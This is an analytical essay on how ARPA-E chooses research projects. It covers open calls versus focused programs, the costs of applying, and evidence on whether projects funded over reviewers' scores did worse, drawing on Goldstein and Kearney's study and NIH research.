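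Program managers can leave a wider margin over existing technology by setting a much higher target. PROPEL-1K's target is 1,000 watt-hours per kilogram, about three and a half times what pv magazine describes as generally available, because the program aims to electrify flights of up to 1,000 miles with as many as 100 people. Existing batteries are unlikely to reach that target soon, but the funded teams may not reach it either. ARPA-E limited its potential loss by giving each of the first 12 projects at most $1.5 million.

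## Choosing between open calls and focused programs

A focused program funds only proposals on the problem its program director chose. For example, a team with a better heat pump cannot apply to ARPA-E's *High-Performance Optimized Recycled Nuclear Isotopes for Gen IV Reactors (HORNIG)* (2026), a call for proposals on recycled material for advanced nuclear reactors. ARPA-E runs OPEN solicitations partly to give such teams somewhere to apply.

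### What each kind of call is for

Jennifer Gerbi, ARPA-E's acting director, values OPEN solicitations for revealing "areas that we had no idea existed" and solutions in areas where the agency has no focused program (Bennet, 2026, *ARPA-E Acting Director Jennifer Gerbi Discusses High-Risk, High-Reward Investments*).

A focused program depends more on the program director's judgment than an OPEN solicitation does. All the teams in a focused program work toward the same numerical targets, so the director can compare their results and apply what one team learns to another's work. But if the director has misjudged what buyers want, every project suffers. Projects from an OPEN solicitation have no common target, so one mistaken assumption is unlikely to undermine them all, but their teams also have less to learn from each other.

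In Federal News Network's *Energy Department widens the hunt for novel energy technologies*, Gerbi says that ARPA-E has no roadmap and that its staff decide from the bottom up what needs doing. But about 16 program directors, most of whom create only one program each, cannot cover all of energy technology. OPEN solicitations bring in ideas from outside this group, but the group still judges them, so an idea that no program director believes in probably won't be funded through either an open call or a focused program.

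### The rounds so far

The Department of Energy lists six OPEN rounds, in 2009, 2012, 2015, 2018, 2021 and 2024. ARPA-E chose 37 projects in the first, which was also its first call of any kind. In the second, it gave 66 projects $130 million, an average of just under $2 million each, according to Power Systems Design. ARPA-E's *Vision OPEN 2024* (2024) offered about $150 million, in awards of between $250,000 and $10 million. If the agency keeps to its three-year schedule, the next round will come in 2027.

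PolyPlus and Johnson Controls won $4.5 million of the 2012 money for a lithium-sulfur battery. ARPA-E had already given PolyPlus $5.0 million through the BEEST program for a lithium-air battery. An OPEN round can therefore also help an established team that has a new idea after the relevant focused program has picked its projects.

### The odds, and what applying costs

OPEN awards are much harder to win. The National Academies found that through 2015, about 2 percent of OPEN concept papers led to selection for award negotiations, compared with about 11 percent in focused programs. The OPEN figure excludes the 2009 round, when the rate was closer to 1 percent.

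At those rates, applicants write about 50 concept papers for each OPEN award and about nine for each focused one. To estimate the work involved, suppose that a concept paper takes a team 40 hours and a full proposal takes 200. ARPA-E selected 24 percent of full proposals across all its programs, or roughly one in four. The hours are guesses, but they give a sense of scale:

| Applicants' effort per award | OPEN | Focused |
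|---|---|---|
| Concept papers | 50 | 9 |
| Hours spent on concept papers | 2,000 | 360 |
| Hours spent on four full proposals | 800 | 800 |
| Total hours | 2,800 | 1,160 |
| Total if all teams had to write full proposals | 10,000 | 1,800 |

At $100 an hour, applicants would spend $280,000 on each OPEN award and $116,000 on each focused one, or about 12 percent and 5 percent of the average award of $2.3 million. The OPEN figure is probably too low, because in 2009 ARPA-E encouraged nine full applications for every project it chose, and writing nine would raise the total to 3,800 hours, or $380,000.

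The concept paper saves applicants 7,200 hours per OPEN award but only 640 per focused award (last row of the table). A funder running an open call should therefore make the first application very short, or it will waste a great deal of applicants' time.

OPEN rounds have a low selection rate because nearly anyone working on energy can apply, so they attract more applications for each dollar available. The low rate doesn't show that ARPA-E chooses more carefully. Rates also vary a lot among focused programs, and a few selected around 30 percent of the teams that sent concept papers. A rate that high could mean that the program director had done a good job of finding suitable teams beforehand, or that the field was small, with few teams to choose from.

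### Comparing proposals that have nothing in common

In a focused program, one program director can compare all the proposals against the same target. If two teams are designing batteries, the director can ask which design is more likely to reach $250 per kilowatt-hour. In an OPEN round, several program directors share the choice, and they may have to compare a battery with a fusion reactor or a new kind of insulation, without a single metric that applies to all three.

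Review scores are of limited help in open calls because the typical full application to ARPA-E has only three reviewers, and reviewers in one field may be harsher than those in another. Suppose that fusion specialists give proposals an average of 3.0 out of five, while battery specialists give an average of 4.0. A fusion proposal with a score of 3.6 is then well above average for its field and a battery proposal with 3.9 is slightly below, but a single ranking would put the battery proposal first. Goldstein and Kearney left OPEN rounds out of their study of how ARPA-E uses scores, so their findings apply only to focused programs.

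A funder could avoid this by ranking proposals within each field, but deciding how much money each field gets would require the same comparison on a larger scale. It could also give each program director a share of the budget to spend freely. This would protect unusual proposals that only one director likes, but it would also turn the open call into several small programs, and ideas between the directors' specialties might have nobody to argue for them.

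Having the program directors debate the choices seems better suited to finding unexpected ideas, since each has to explain to people outside the field why an idea matters. But debate favors whoever argues best, and program directors might trade support for each other's favorites. ARPA-E's director makes the final choice and can refuse such trades, although one person is unlikely to know enough about every field to spot them all.

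### Why ARPA-E does not take ideas all year

Each DARPA office keeps a standing announcement that lets researchers submit ideas at any time, even ideas outside the office's current programs. ARPA-E's OPEN rounds have usually accepted submissions for about 90 to 120 days, according to the National Academies, and in 2024 applicants had only eight weeks after the call to submit concept papers. Someone who has an idea just after the deadline may wait almost three years for the next round. If ideas arise at a steady rate, the average wait is about 18 months.

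The 2017 committee thought ARPA-E probably could not copy DARPA's system without a larger and more certain budget. DARPA's budget was roughly ten times as large. Unlike DARPA, ARPA-E also faced the threat of having its budget cut to zero, which is why it sets aside each project's full cost at the start. A standing call would require ARPA-E to hold money back for proposals that had not yet arrived, while its next budget was in doubt.

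Uncertainty about ARPA-E's budget explains the lack of a standing open call better than the budget's size does. A standing call that spends $50 million a year costs the same as a $150 million round every three years, and ARPA-E could have afforded one from the $420 million it had for projects in fiscal 2025. The law doesn't seem to be an obstacle either, since the appropriation language that the Department of Energy proposed for fiscal 2026 would let the agency keep its project money until it had spent it. But an agency facing deep cuts has good reason to commit its money quickly, because unspent funds are easy to take back.

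A smaller budget would make even the periodic open rounds difficult. The administration requested $160 million for ARPA-E's projects in fiscal 2026, and an open round as large as the one in 2024 would have used nearly all of it. The agency instead planned up to four focused calls that year.

### Smaller routes for untested ideas

ARPA-E has since created some standing calls of its own, on a much smaller scale. *Exploratory Topics* (2022) stayed open continuously and shared a budget of about $10 million with a companion call. But applicants had to address topics on the agency's list, each with its own deadline.

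ARPA-E's *Spurring Projects to Advance Energy Research and Knowledge Swiftly (SPARKS)* comes closer to DARPA's approach. Govly's *DOE ARPA-E SPARKS Program* (2023) lists the call as running from November 2023 to September 2029. According to the call text posted by the New Jersey Institute of Technology, a SPARKS award can pay for a test of a new concept in an area that the agency doesn't currently support. It can also pay for an analysis or early experiments that help the agency design a later focused program. The second use seems especially valuable because a small award could show whether a technical target is physically plausible before a program director commits $30 million or more to it.

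Executive Gov reported that SPARKS would provide up to $10 million over 18 months, or less than $7 million a year. OPEN rounds of the 2024 size, held every three years, average about $50 million a year. With SPARKS, researchers with a new idea no longer have to wait for the next OPEN round, but most of the money for unsolicited ideas still comes through OPEN.

IGNIITE (Inspiring Generations of New Innovators to Impact Technologies in Energy) funds early-career researchers. According to the copy of the call posted by NJIT, ARPA-E created it because peer review favors people with longer track records, even though disruptive ideas often come from early-career researchers. The first round, in 2024, awarded about $11.5 million. NREL's *Inspiring and Creative* (2024) notes that it was unusual for ARPA-E because it funded individual researchers rather than project teams. According to the Association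 of American Universities, the 2025 round had 18 awardees, and four of the 2024 awardees won an extra year of funding.

For the current round, ARPA-E's *Inspiring Generations of New Innovators to Impact Technologies in Energy 2026* (2026) offers about $10 million in awards of up to $500,000, enough to fund 20 researchers at the maximum amount. The agency's director may later add $250,000 to continue a project. The research can be at a very early stage, and ARPA-E accepts proposals for an "extremely creative, but partial solution". The awards are generally grants, while most ARPA-E awards are cooperative agreements, so the agency probably has less power to redirect the work.

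IGNIITE keeps outside reviewers and lets applicants answer their comments. It reduces the advantage of a long track record by accepting only early-career researchers, who then compete only with each other. Other funders could copy this simple fix without changing how they review proposals. It doesn't help older researchers who are new to a field, though their record in it may be just as short.

IGNIITE isn't especially quick. ARPA-E published the 2026 call on April 23, with concept papers due on May 29 and full applications on August 26. It expected to choose awardees in October and start their two-year projects in January 2027, about nine months after the call. The original plan was a month faster. Nine months is a long wait for $500,000, particularly for someone who doesn't yet have a permanent job.

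In December 2026, ARPA-E began testing FASTER, an approach to exploratory research meant to shorten such delays. According to Patel, its aims include making quicker decisions, finding ideas from outside the established programs, and cultivating scientific talent. These aims overlap with those of SPARKS and IGNIITE, so FASTER's main contribution would have to be its speed. Shortening the process makes most sense for small awards. A bad $500,000 award wastes a tenth as much money as a bad $5 million one, and if both go through the same steps, the paperwork for the smaller award costs ten times as much per dollar of research. FASTER is only days old, so it has no results to judge.

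### When to use which

We lack good evidence on whether OPEN or focused projects do better. Selection rates measure how hard an award was to win, not what the awardee then achieved. Comparing patents or private investment would not settle the question either. OPEN projects come from a larger pool of applicants, which might make them better on average even if open calls were a poor way to direct research. The two groups also cover different technologies, and a software company can attract investors much sooner than a reactor company. A fairer test would compare OPEN and focused projects that started in the same year and worked on similar technologies.

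Without that evidence, the choice depends mostly on how much the funder already knows. A focused program makes sense when the funder can name a neglected problem, state what a solution would have to achieve, and find enough teams with different approaches to it. An open call is more useful when the funder is new to a field or suspects that its staff are missing something. Even the rejected concept papers show what researchers would like to work on. If several point to the same neglected problem, a program director can build a focused program around it.

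Alignment research probably needs more open funding than energy does, at least at first. Researchers disagree about which approaches are promising, and a focused program would commit a large share of the money to one person's answer. But the field has fewer people, and losing applications take up time they could spend on research. An open call with a two-page first application would reduce the time lost. Waiting 18 months for the next round would also be worse in AI than in energy, since the systems a researcher wanted to study might be obsolete by then. A private funder with a secure budget has less reason than ARPA-E to make people wait, and could keep a small open call running all year alongside one or two focused programs.

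## Selecting proposals that reviewers scored lower

In ARPA-E's first six years, roughly half of the projects it funded would have lost to others under a strict ranking by reviewers' scores.

### How the review works

Each reviewer scores a full proposal from 1 to 5 on impact, technical merit, the team and the management plan. ARPA-E sets the weights separately in each call. The most common weights, used in SUPERHOT, are 30 percent each for impact, merit and the team, and 10 percent for the plan. For HORNIG, its program on recycled nuclear fuel, ARPA-E chose 35 percent each for impact and merit, 20 percent for the plan and 10 percent for the team.

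The weights can matter a great deal to a team with a good idea and a short track record. If a reviewer gives such a team 5 for impact, 4 for merit, 2 for qualifications and 4 for its plan, its overall score is 3.7 with the usual weights but 4.15 with HORNIG's. That difference could rank it above many competitors.

Most proposals get two to four reviewers, with an average of three. The reviewers come from universities, companies and government, and must disclose conflicts of interest. Applicants cannot nominate them. According to the National Academies, the Merit Review Board reads the reviews, draws up lists of proposals to discuss, and meets the reviewers in person. ARPA-E treats an applicant's reply to the reviews as an extension of the proposal and doesn't score it separately. A team can therefore answer a damaging objection and win an award despite low scores.

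ARPA-E may also interview applicants or visit their laboratories before deciding. The program director then considers the proposals, the reviews and the replies, and recommends which proposals to fund. Staff told Goldstein and Kearney that the agency's director follows the vast majority of these recommendations. The approval step may still affect which proposals are recommended, since program directors who expect to defend their choices have a reason to drop weak ones beforehand.

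### One program director's account

Most of the 66 winners of ARPA-E's 2012 OPEN round had bad marks from at least one reviewer who was sure the idea would never work, according to *White House Attacks on ARPA-E Endanger US Energy Innovation* (Branz, 2017). Branz was one of four lead program directors who had about two months to sort more than 4,000 concept papers and decide which teams to encourage. With help from technical staff and outside reviewers, they debated the papers and devised algorithms to make better use of the reviewers' opinions. They kept the proposals that had "at least one extremely enthusiastic reader". Each program director then made the final choices in one technical area and defended them to the agency's leaders.

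Branz wrote this account five years later to defend ARPA-E against a White House plan to abolish it, and so had a reason to make the process sound bold. But the rule is specific, and Goldstein and Kearney found a similar pattern in focused programs, which they studied separately.

Under Branz's rule, a hostile review makes no difference as long as another reviewer loves the idea. But a reviewer may love a mediocre proposal by chance. If each reviewer has a 10 percent chance of loving it, the chance that at least one will is 27 percent with three reviewers and 47 percent with six. A funder that uses this rule should therefore give every proposal the same number of reviewers. It also needs someone to check whether the enthusiast's reasons are sound, which is the program director's job at ARPA-E.

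### Counting the promoted proposals

Goldstein and Kearney call a funded proposal "promoted" if its score was too low to win under a strict ranking. They looked at 1,216 full proposals submitted to 33 focused programs between 2009 and 2015, of which ARPA-E selected 31 percent.

BEEST, the 2010 program on car batteries, for example, received 74 full proposals, and Goldstein and Kearney's data show that nine were selected. Goldstein and Kearney ranked all 74 by mean score and used the ninth-highest score as the cutoff. Any winner that scored below the cutoff counts as promoted, because it took the place of a higher-scoring proposal that would have won if ARPA-E had funded the top nine.

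They repeated this with two other rankings, one by each proposal's lowest score and one by its highest. For the 165 projects that had finished by the end of 2015, the results were:

| Ranking by | What the ranking favors | Projects that count as promoted |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest score | Proposals that no reviewer disliked | 52% |
| Mean score | Proposals with good scores overall | 55% |
| Highest score | Proposals that at least one reviewer loved | 47% |

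About 27 percent of the projects would have won under all three rankings, 28 percent under none, and the other 45 percent under one or two. So even a funder that always follows the scores has to decide how to combine them, and that decision alone could change much of what it funds.

Goldstein and Kearney estimate that if selection had been unrelated to scores, close to 69 percent of projects would have been promoted, since ARPA-E rejected 69 percent of proposals. In fact 55 percent were, which suggests that scores had some influence.

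But 69 percent is probably too high a benchmark, because some programs are much more selective than others. Suppose two programs each receive 100 proposals, and one funds 10 while the other funds 50. Together they reject 70 percent. If both picked winners at random, about 9 of the 10 winners in the selective program would fall below its cutoff, as would 25 of the 50 in the other. In total, 34 of the 60 winners, or 57 percent, would fall below the cutoff. This example is more extreme than ARPA-E's programs as a whole, but it shows that 55 percent may be closer to chance than the 69 percent benchmark suggests.

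### Why the National Academies reported 49 percent

In 2017 the National Academies put the share of promoted projects at 49 percent, using an analysis Goldstein and Kearney did for them. That version set the cutoff at the point where a program's money would have run out, instead of after a set number of projects.

The figure may be lower because the two figures cover different projects, since the 55 percent includes only finished ones. The different cutoff probably doesn't explain it. When Goldstein and Kearney tried a budget-based cutoff in their 2024 paper, it was higher for nearly every program, which would make more projects count as promoted. Either way, about half of ARPA-E's projects would not have been selected under a strict ranking.

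The Academies also found that the share of promoted projects varied from about 30 percent to 91 percent across focused programs, and suggested that program directors may not all use their discretion to the same degree. But differences in selectivity could produce the same range. If programs chose proposals at random, about 90 percent of the winners would count as promoted in a program that funded 10 percent of its proposals, compared with 30 percent in one that funded 70 percent. ARPA-E's programs selected between 10 and 70 percent of their full proposals, so the share could vary about this much even if every program director treated scores the same way. A fairer comparison would set each program's share against the share expected by chance at its selection rate.

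### How closely selection followed the scores

The promoted measure also treats a proposal just below the cutoff the same as one near the bottom of the ranking. Goldstein and Kearney therefore used regressions to estimate how much a proposal's chance of selection rose with its score, comparing proposals within the same program.

| One more point on a proposal's | Actual rise in chance of selection | Rise if ARPA-E had ranked strictly by that score |
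|---|---|---|
| Mean score | 19 percentage points | 47 |
| Highest score | 17 | 42 |
| Lowest score | 8 | About 40 |

An increase of 19 percentage points is large when the average proposal has a 31 percent chance of being selected, but it is less than half of what strict ranking by score would produce. A proposal's mean score and the program it applied to together account for only 13 percent of the variation in selection.

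The scores for impact and technical merit predicted selection. The scores for the team and the management plan had little or no relationship with selection, even though they usually made up 40 percent of the total. Active project management may be part of the reason, since a program director can later help a team recruit people or change its plan but can do much less about a poor idea.

### The preference for a champion

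Suppose three reviewers each give two proposals an overall score:

| | Steady proposal | Divisive proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Scores | 3.5, 3.5, 3.5 | 5, 3.5, 2 |
| Ranking by lowest score | Wins with 3.5 | Loses with 2 |
| Ranking by mean score | Ties at 3.5 | Ties at 3.5 |
| Ranking by highest score | Loses with 3.5 | Wins with 5 |

Goldstein and Kearney found that among proposals with the same mean score, ARPA-E was more likely to select those that reviewers disagreed about more. They measured disagreement by the standard deviation of the scores. Each extra point of standard deviation raised the chance of selection by about 14 percentage points, so a proposal with a standard deviation of 1.5 would have an advantage of roughly 20 percentage points over one with the same mean and a standard deviation of 0.

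ARPA-E tended to fund proposals that at least one reviewer rated highly, and a harsh review from someone else didn't seem to count against them. When Goldstein and Kearney put the highest and lowest scores into the same regression, an extra point on the highest score raised the chance of selection by 16 percentage points, while the lowest score made no detectable difference. Program directors therefore don't seem to have valued disagreement for its own sake.

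Adding the median score to the regression makes the most favorable reviewer's score look less decisive. For a proposal with three reviewers, the lowest, median and highest scores are the three reviewers' scores, so this regression estimates how closely selection followed each of them. An extra point from the middle reviewer raised the chance of selection by about 16 percentage points, and one from the most favorable reviewer raised it by about 6. The least favorable reviewer's score again made no detectable difference. On these estimates, program directors gave the most weight to the middle reviewer, which is more cautious than Branz's rule.

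Some proposals had only one or two reviews, too few to measure disagreement reliably. When Goldstein and Kearney excluded proposals with fewer than three reviews, the effect of disagreement was no longer statistically significant, but the effect of the highest score became larger and more significant, even after controlling for the median score. The preference for champions is therefore better supported than the preference for disagreement.

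### What the reviewers wrote

Several program directors told Goldstein and Kearney that they ignored the scores and read the reviewers' comments. To test whether the comments mattered, the researchers counted how often reviewers used each of 15 adjectives, such as "innovative", "risky" and "impossible".

Of the 15 words tested, only "creative" predicted selection after accounting for the mean score. If one of three reviewers called a proposal creative, its chance of selection was about 13 percentage points higher than that of a proposal with the same mean score in the same program. But the word appeared in only 2 percent of the 3,561 reviews, or about 70 of them. And even if none of the 15 words mattered, there would be about a 14 percent chance that at least one would pass the strict significance test that "creative" passed. Basing a selection rule on this result would therefore be a mistake.

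ARPA-E's reviewers gave higher scores, on average, to proposals they called risky or ambitious in their comments, which complicates the usual complaint that reviewers punish risk. Calling a proposal novel made no difference to its score. By contrast, in an experiment by Boudreau and colleagues, cited by the National Academies, evaluators gave lower scores to highly novel research proposals. ARPA-E's reviewers may have behaved differently because the agency asks them to look for "transformational" ideas. If so, funders might reduce some of the bias against novelty by changing their instructions to reviewers.

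### Other reasons to depart from the scores

A program director may fund a lower-scoring proposal to avoid relying on a single approach. Suppose the three best-scoring proposals in a battery program all use the same material, which has a 20 percent chance of working. If it fails, all three projects fail. Three different approaches with the same odds would give the program a 49 percent chance of at least one success, if their outcomes were independent. In 2012, program directors told the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, that they funded a range of technologies and levels of risk for this reason. Individual reviewers see only a few of the proposals, so they are poorly placed to judge which combination to fund.

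ARPA-E's written rules allow it to select proposals that reviewers scored lower. For HORNIG, it may consider whether a project balances its portfolio by technology, risk, region or type of organization, whether the project would have trouble finding money elsewhere, and how far it advances "the President's policy priorities". A lower-scoring proposal can therefore win for reasons unrelated to scientific boldness. Supporters of peer review value its resistance to political influence, and a funder that gives its staff discretion loses some of that protection.

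Program directors' personal taste probably matters too. Some told Goldstein and Kearney that they wanted a mix of safe and risky projects, while others preferred high-risk projects throughout. Goldstein and Kearney could not measure these differences because that would require many decisions by the same person across several programs, and most program directors create only one program.

Program directors may also know which reviewers to trust. Staff said they sometimes discounted a review from someone who worked far outside the proposal's subject or tended to give low scores. A director who corrects for this may be following the experts more closely than the raw scores suggest. Goldstein and Kearney could not test this either, since half of the 553 reviewers had written six reviews or fewer.

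Finally, the scores are noisy. With three reviewers and typical disagreement, a proposal's mean score has a standard error of around 0.4 points. If the cutoff is 3.8, a proposal that scored 3.6 might easily have scored above it with different reviewers. A program manager who funds that proposal is hardly overruling the reviewers, but the proposal still counts as promoted. This may be one reason promoted projects later performed about as well as the others on early measures.

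These results are correlations. A program director who reads a proposal and independently likes what the reviewers liked will seem to be following their scores. The data also end in 2015, before much of the shift toward late-career hires that Lowry describes, so we can't tell whether today's program directors promote as many proposals.

### Giving reviewers the same power

A funder that doesn't want to rely on program directors could build a preference for proposals with a champion into peer review. Carson, Graff Zivin and Shrader found that scientists have some preference for funding proposals that divide reviewers, and that this preference is strongest among those with the most expertise on a proposal. They estimate that taking experts' preferences into account would change marginal funding decisions for 10 percent of projects in a review process like that of the National Institutes of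 Health. This suggests that averaging scores discards information reviewers would want funders to consider. The preference weakens but doesn't disappear as budgets get tighter, so a funder facing cuts may go back to favoring proposals that reviewers agree on.

The Institute for Progress, a think tank on science and innovation policy, supports hiring program officers with the power to make funding decisions. It also recommends that agencies try "golden tickets", which let an individual reviewer champion a proposal that the rest of the panel might reject. This is a more formal version of Branz's rule, and it could be harder to abuse if each reviewer gets only one ticket. If a single top score were enough to win funding, reviewers could give one to every friend who applied. A reviewer who uses their only golden ticket on a friend's proposal can't use it on a better one.

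## Did the lower-scored projects do worse?

Goldstein and Kearney looked at the results of 165 projects from focused programs that finished by the end of 2015 and cost ARPA-E $393 million in total. On average, promoted projects did about as well as those that would have won on their scores alone. This is mildly encouraging for supporters of discretion, but the study was too small to rule out a large difference in either direction. It also couldn't show what would have happened if ARPA-E had followed the scores.

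### What the projects produced

Goldstein and Kearney measured early progress by publications, patent applications and "market engagement". A project showed market engagement if it led to private funding, a further government partnership, a new company, a stock market listing, an acquisition or a commercial product. A quarter of the projects had none of the three, and 8 percent had all three.

The researchers compared promoted projects with others in the same program, adjusting for the size of the initial award and the type of organization leading the project. Promoted projects were 7 percentage points more likely to have led to a publication before the adjustment for organization type, and 7 points less likely after it. Neither difference was statistically significant, but the reversal suggests that universities, which tend to publish more than companies, led a larger share of the promoted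 projects.

The table below shows the results for projects with low mean scores after both adjustments. The last column gives 95 percent confidence intervals, calculated from the published standard errors. Each interval is roughly the range of true differences compatible with the data.

| Result | Share of all projects | Difference for promoted projects | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one publication | 45% | 6 points lower | 20 lower to 9 higher |
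| At least one patent application | 42% | 3 points higher | 20 lower to 25 higher |
| Market engagement | 32% | 3 points higher | 14 lower to 20 higher |
| Any of the three | 75% | 4 points higher | 10 lower to 18 higher |
| All three | 8% | 2 points lower | 16 lower to 13 higher |

Goldstein and Kearney also found no clear difference in the number of publications, highly cited publications or patents granted, or in the amount of private funding.

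### When one reviewer disliked the proposal

The results look worse for projects that count as promoted when proposals are ranked by their lowest score, meaning that at least one reviewer scored them too low to win under that ranking. These projects were 14 percentage points less likely to lead to a patent application, with an interval from 1 to 27 points. They were also 11 points less likely to produce any of the three results, though this interval runs from 23 points less likely to 1 point more likely.

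Program directors seem to have paid little attention to the least favorable reviewer when choosing projects. If the 14-point gap is real, harsh reviewers may sometimes have noticed problems the directors should have taken more seriously.

But it could easily be a fluke. Goldstein and Kearney ran 15 of these comparisons (five results for each of three rankings). The patent finding is significant at the usual 5 percent level, but the other only at 10 percent. We'd expect one or two of the 15 to pass the looser threshold by chance alone. The two findings also overlap, since a patent application is one of the three results counted in the other finding.

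A further comparison doesn't show a consistent pattern either. Projects that would have lost under all three rankings were 22 percentage points less likely to lead to a patent application than projects that would have lost under one or two. Projects that would have won under all three were also less likely to do so than this middle group, by 9 points, although they should have done best if low scores reliably predicted worse outcomes. Neither difference was statistically significant.

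### Why finding no difference is weak evidence

In their discussion, Goldstein and Kearney write that ARPA-E gained riskier and more creative ideas "without any tradeoff in short-term research outputs". Their abstract is more careful and says only that there was no *significant* tradeoff. (Kearney also invests for a firm that backs some ARPA-E companies, which is a reason to prefer the careful version.)

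The interval for patent applications is too wide to show whether promoted projects did better or worse than the others. Overall, 42 percent of the projects led to an application. That average would result if 33 percent of promoted projects and 53 percent of the others led to one, which would be a serious drawback of discretion. It would also result if 53 percent of promoted projects and 28 percent of the others did. The study cannot confidently rule out either possibility.

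If promoted projects really were 10 percentage points less likely to lead to a patent application, a study like this, with a standard error of nearly 12 points, would detect the gap only about one time in seven. The true gap would have to be around 32 points for the study to have an 80 percent chance of detecting it.

A funder could reasonably conclude from these results that discretion wasn't a disaster at ARPA-E. That might be enough for someone who already doubted peer review, but it shouldn't persuade anyone who had good reasons to expect a moderate loss.

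### The proposals ARPA-E turned down

Goldstein and Kearney use the word "demoted" for the higher-scoring proposals that lost their places to promoted ones. To find out whether discretion helped, we'd need to compare the promoted projects with what the demoted ones would have achieved. Goldstein and Kearney acknowledge that they couldn't do this, because they had no results for proposals that ARPA-E rejected.

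Suppose a program funds five high-scoring proposals and five promoted ones, and rejects five other high-scoring proposals to make room. Two projects in each funded group lead to a patent, so the promoted projects look as good as the others. The director's choices gained the program a patent if only one of the rejected proposals would have led to one, but lost it a patent if three would have. Goldstein and Kearney's data would look the same in both cases.

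Program directors also chose which high-scoring proposals to keep, so even if the two funded groups performed equally well, we wouldn't know why. Directors may be good at finding strong proposals that reviewers underrated. Or perhaps nobody, including directors and reviewers, can predict which plausible proposals will succeed. Discretion would then do no harm, but a lottery among the plausible proposals would work just as well and wouldn't require hiring expensive experts.

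Projects also change after review, which further complicates comparing their scores with their outcomes. *Examining the Predictive Validity of NIH Peer Review Scores*, an analysis of 39,337 applications to the National Institutes of Health (NIH), found that funded projects differed from the applications that reviewers had scored, and that the differences were larger for applications with worse scores. Something similar probably happens at ARPA-E, where teams answer the reviewers and then negotiate milestones before receiving money. A promoted project might do well because the program director fixed a weakness that reviewers had correctly identified. That would be a success for active project management, and copying the selection method without such management would be risky.

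### Rare successes and short histories

ARPA-E accepts many failures in the hope of a few very large successes, so the average project may not matter much. Goldstein and Kearney expect the agency's full impact to take decades. They suggest that promoted projects may produce both more failures and more large successes than the others.

It would be hard to tell even with much better data. Suppose 3 in 100 promoted projects lead to a breakthrough, compared with 1 in 100 ordinary ones, a threefold difference. Among the 165 projects, we'd expect about three breakthroughs from the promoted group and one from the rest, which could easily be due to luck. A study would need roughly 770 projects in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. The two groups combined would include most of the roughly 1,700 projects ARPA-E has ever funded.

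The early measures also favor projects that produce results quickly. Goldstein and Kearney counted publications and patent applications only up to the end of 2015, so a team that finished that December had no time afterwards to write up its results. They also left out projects that were still running. Since ARPA-E often extends projects, some of the most promising ones may be missing from the data.

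Two companies show how misleading early results can be. According to Grist, the geothermal company Fervo received ARPA-E support as early as 2019 and went public in 2026. That took about seven years, longer than the six years Goldstein and Kearney's study covered. Natron Energy, which used ARPA-E money to develop sodium-ion batteries, would have looked like a success in 2024, when it announced a $1.4 billion factory. It failed to find investors for the factory and shut down in 2025.

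### What other funders have found

NIH provides much more data on whether reviewers can predict success. Li and Agha (2015) studied more than 130,000 NIH grants awarded over nearly 30 years. Among applicants with similar track records, a score one standard deviation worse was associated with 7 percent fewer publications, 15 percent fewer citations and 14 percent fewer patents. Reviewers therefore seem to learn something from a proposal that they couldn't learn from the applicant's résumé.

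If ARPA-E's scores were as informative as NIH's, a project with a score one standard deviation worse might have about a 36 percent chance of leading to a patent application instead of 42 percent. That gap of 6 percentage points is half the standard error in Goldstein and Kearney's comparison, so ARPA-E's reviewers could be as good at prediction as NIH's even though the comparison found no difference.

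Reviewers may be better at rejecting weak proposals than at ranking strong ones. *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity* (Fang, Bowen and Casadevall, 2016) reanalyzed the 102,740 grants in the top fifth of the NIH rankings and found that scores were a poor guide to which would be most productive. This supports giving staff some freedom near the top of the ranking, but it gives less support for funding a proposal from near the bottom.

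Studies of funded grants can also make scores look less useful than they are. *Examining the Predictive Validity of NIH Peer Review Scores* analyzed data in which only 17 percent of applications were funded, and most of those had very good scores. This group therefore reveals little about whether reviewers can tell strong applications from weak ones. A fair test would include all applications, or a random sample from across the range of scores. ARPA-E's projects are more informative because about half of them scored below the cutoff, although program directors didn't choose those at random.

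Boudreau and colleagues found in an experiment that evaluators were biased against novel proposals. This bias gives program directors a good reason to depart from the scores, but it doesn't show whether they can pick out the novel proposals that will work.

Research on people who overrule a score is more discouraging. *Administrative discretion in scientific funding* (Ginther and Heggeness, 2020) studied NIH postdoctoral fellowships, where staff could depart from the reviewers' ranking, and found that peer review predicted the fellows' later research success better than staff discretion did. This is probably the closest comparison to ARPA-E, since it also involves science funding officials who overrule reviewers. However, NIH staff were choosing people at the start of their careers and hadn't designed a program around a technical target.

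*Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2018) found something similar outside science, at 15 companies that introduced a test for applicants to low-skilled service jobs. Managers who more often hired against the test's recommendations ended up with worse hires on average, which suggests that many were biased or mistaken rather than better informed. ARPA-E's program directors have far more expertise than these managers and are looking for a few exceptional results instead of a reliable workforce, but the managers presumably also thought they had good reasons to overrule the test.

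Discretion can also make it easier to favor some applicants over others. *Racial inequity in grant funding from the US National Institutes of Health* looks at applications ranked between the 35th and 59th percentiles, where lower is better. NIH usually funds few applications in this range. It funded an estimated 119 from white researchers and none from Black researchers. This isn't strong evidence of bias on its own, because Black researchers submit only about 1.5 percent of all NIH applications. If the same share applied to these funded projects, there would be about a 17 percent chance of seeing none from Black researchers. Still, a funder that lets staff depart from the scores should at least keep records of who benefits.

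There is less evidence on champion rules, which let one strong supporter get a proposal funded. The Gates Foundation's Grand Challenges Explorations program and some groups of angel investors, who put their own money into young companies, also use them. Carson and colleagues' research supports such rules, but they studied which proposals scientists would choose to fund and didn't track how the projects turned out.

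### Awardees and rejected applicants

The National Academies' 2026 review compared awardees with applicants that ARPA-E rejected and found the gap in patents and follow-on funding that Lowry reports. Grist describes awardees as "much more likely" to get both.

This is useful evidence about ARPA-E as a whole, but weak evidence on whether program directors should overrule reviewers. The winners received money, supervision and help finding investors that the losers didn't, so we'd expect the winners to gain more patents even if ARPA-E had picked them at random. The rejected group also includes both demoted proposals and ones that the reviewers and the program director all disliked. The winners could therefore do much better than the losers even if the demoted proposals were better than the promoted ones.

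Separating the rejected applicants by score would help a little, because the Academies could then compare promoted projects with demoted ones. But only the promoted projects would have received ARPA-E funding.

Another approach is to compare ARPA-E's projects with research funded by other offices in the US Department of Energy. Goldstein and Narayanamurti did this in *Simultaneous Pursuit of Discovery and Invention in the US Department of Energy*, using nearly 4,000 awards from 2010 to 2015. ARPA-E's awards were significantly more likely than similar ones to lead to both a publication and a patent. Every team had funding, so funding alone can't explain the gap. But ARPA-E also differs from the other offices in its staff, its technical targets and how it manages projects, so we can't attribute the gap to discretion in selection.

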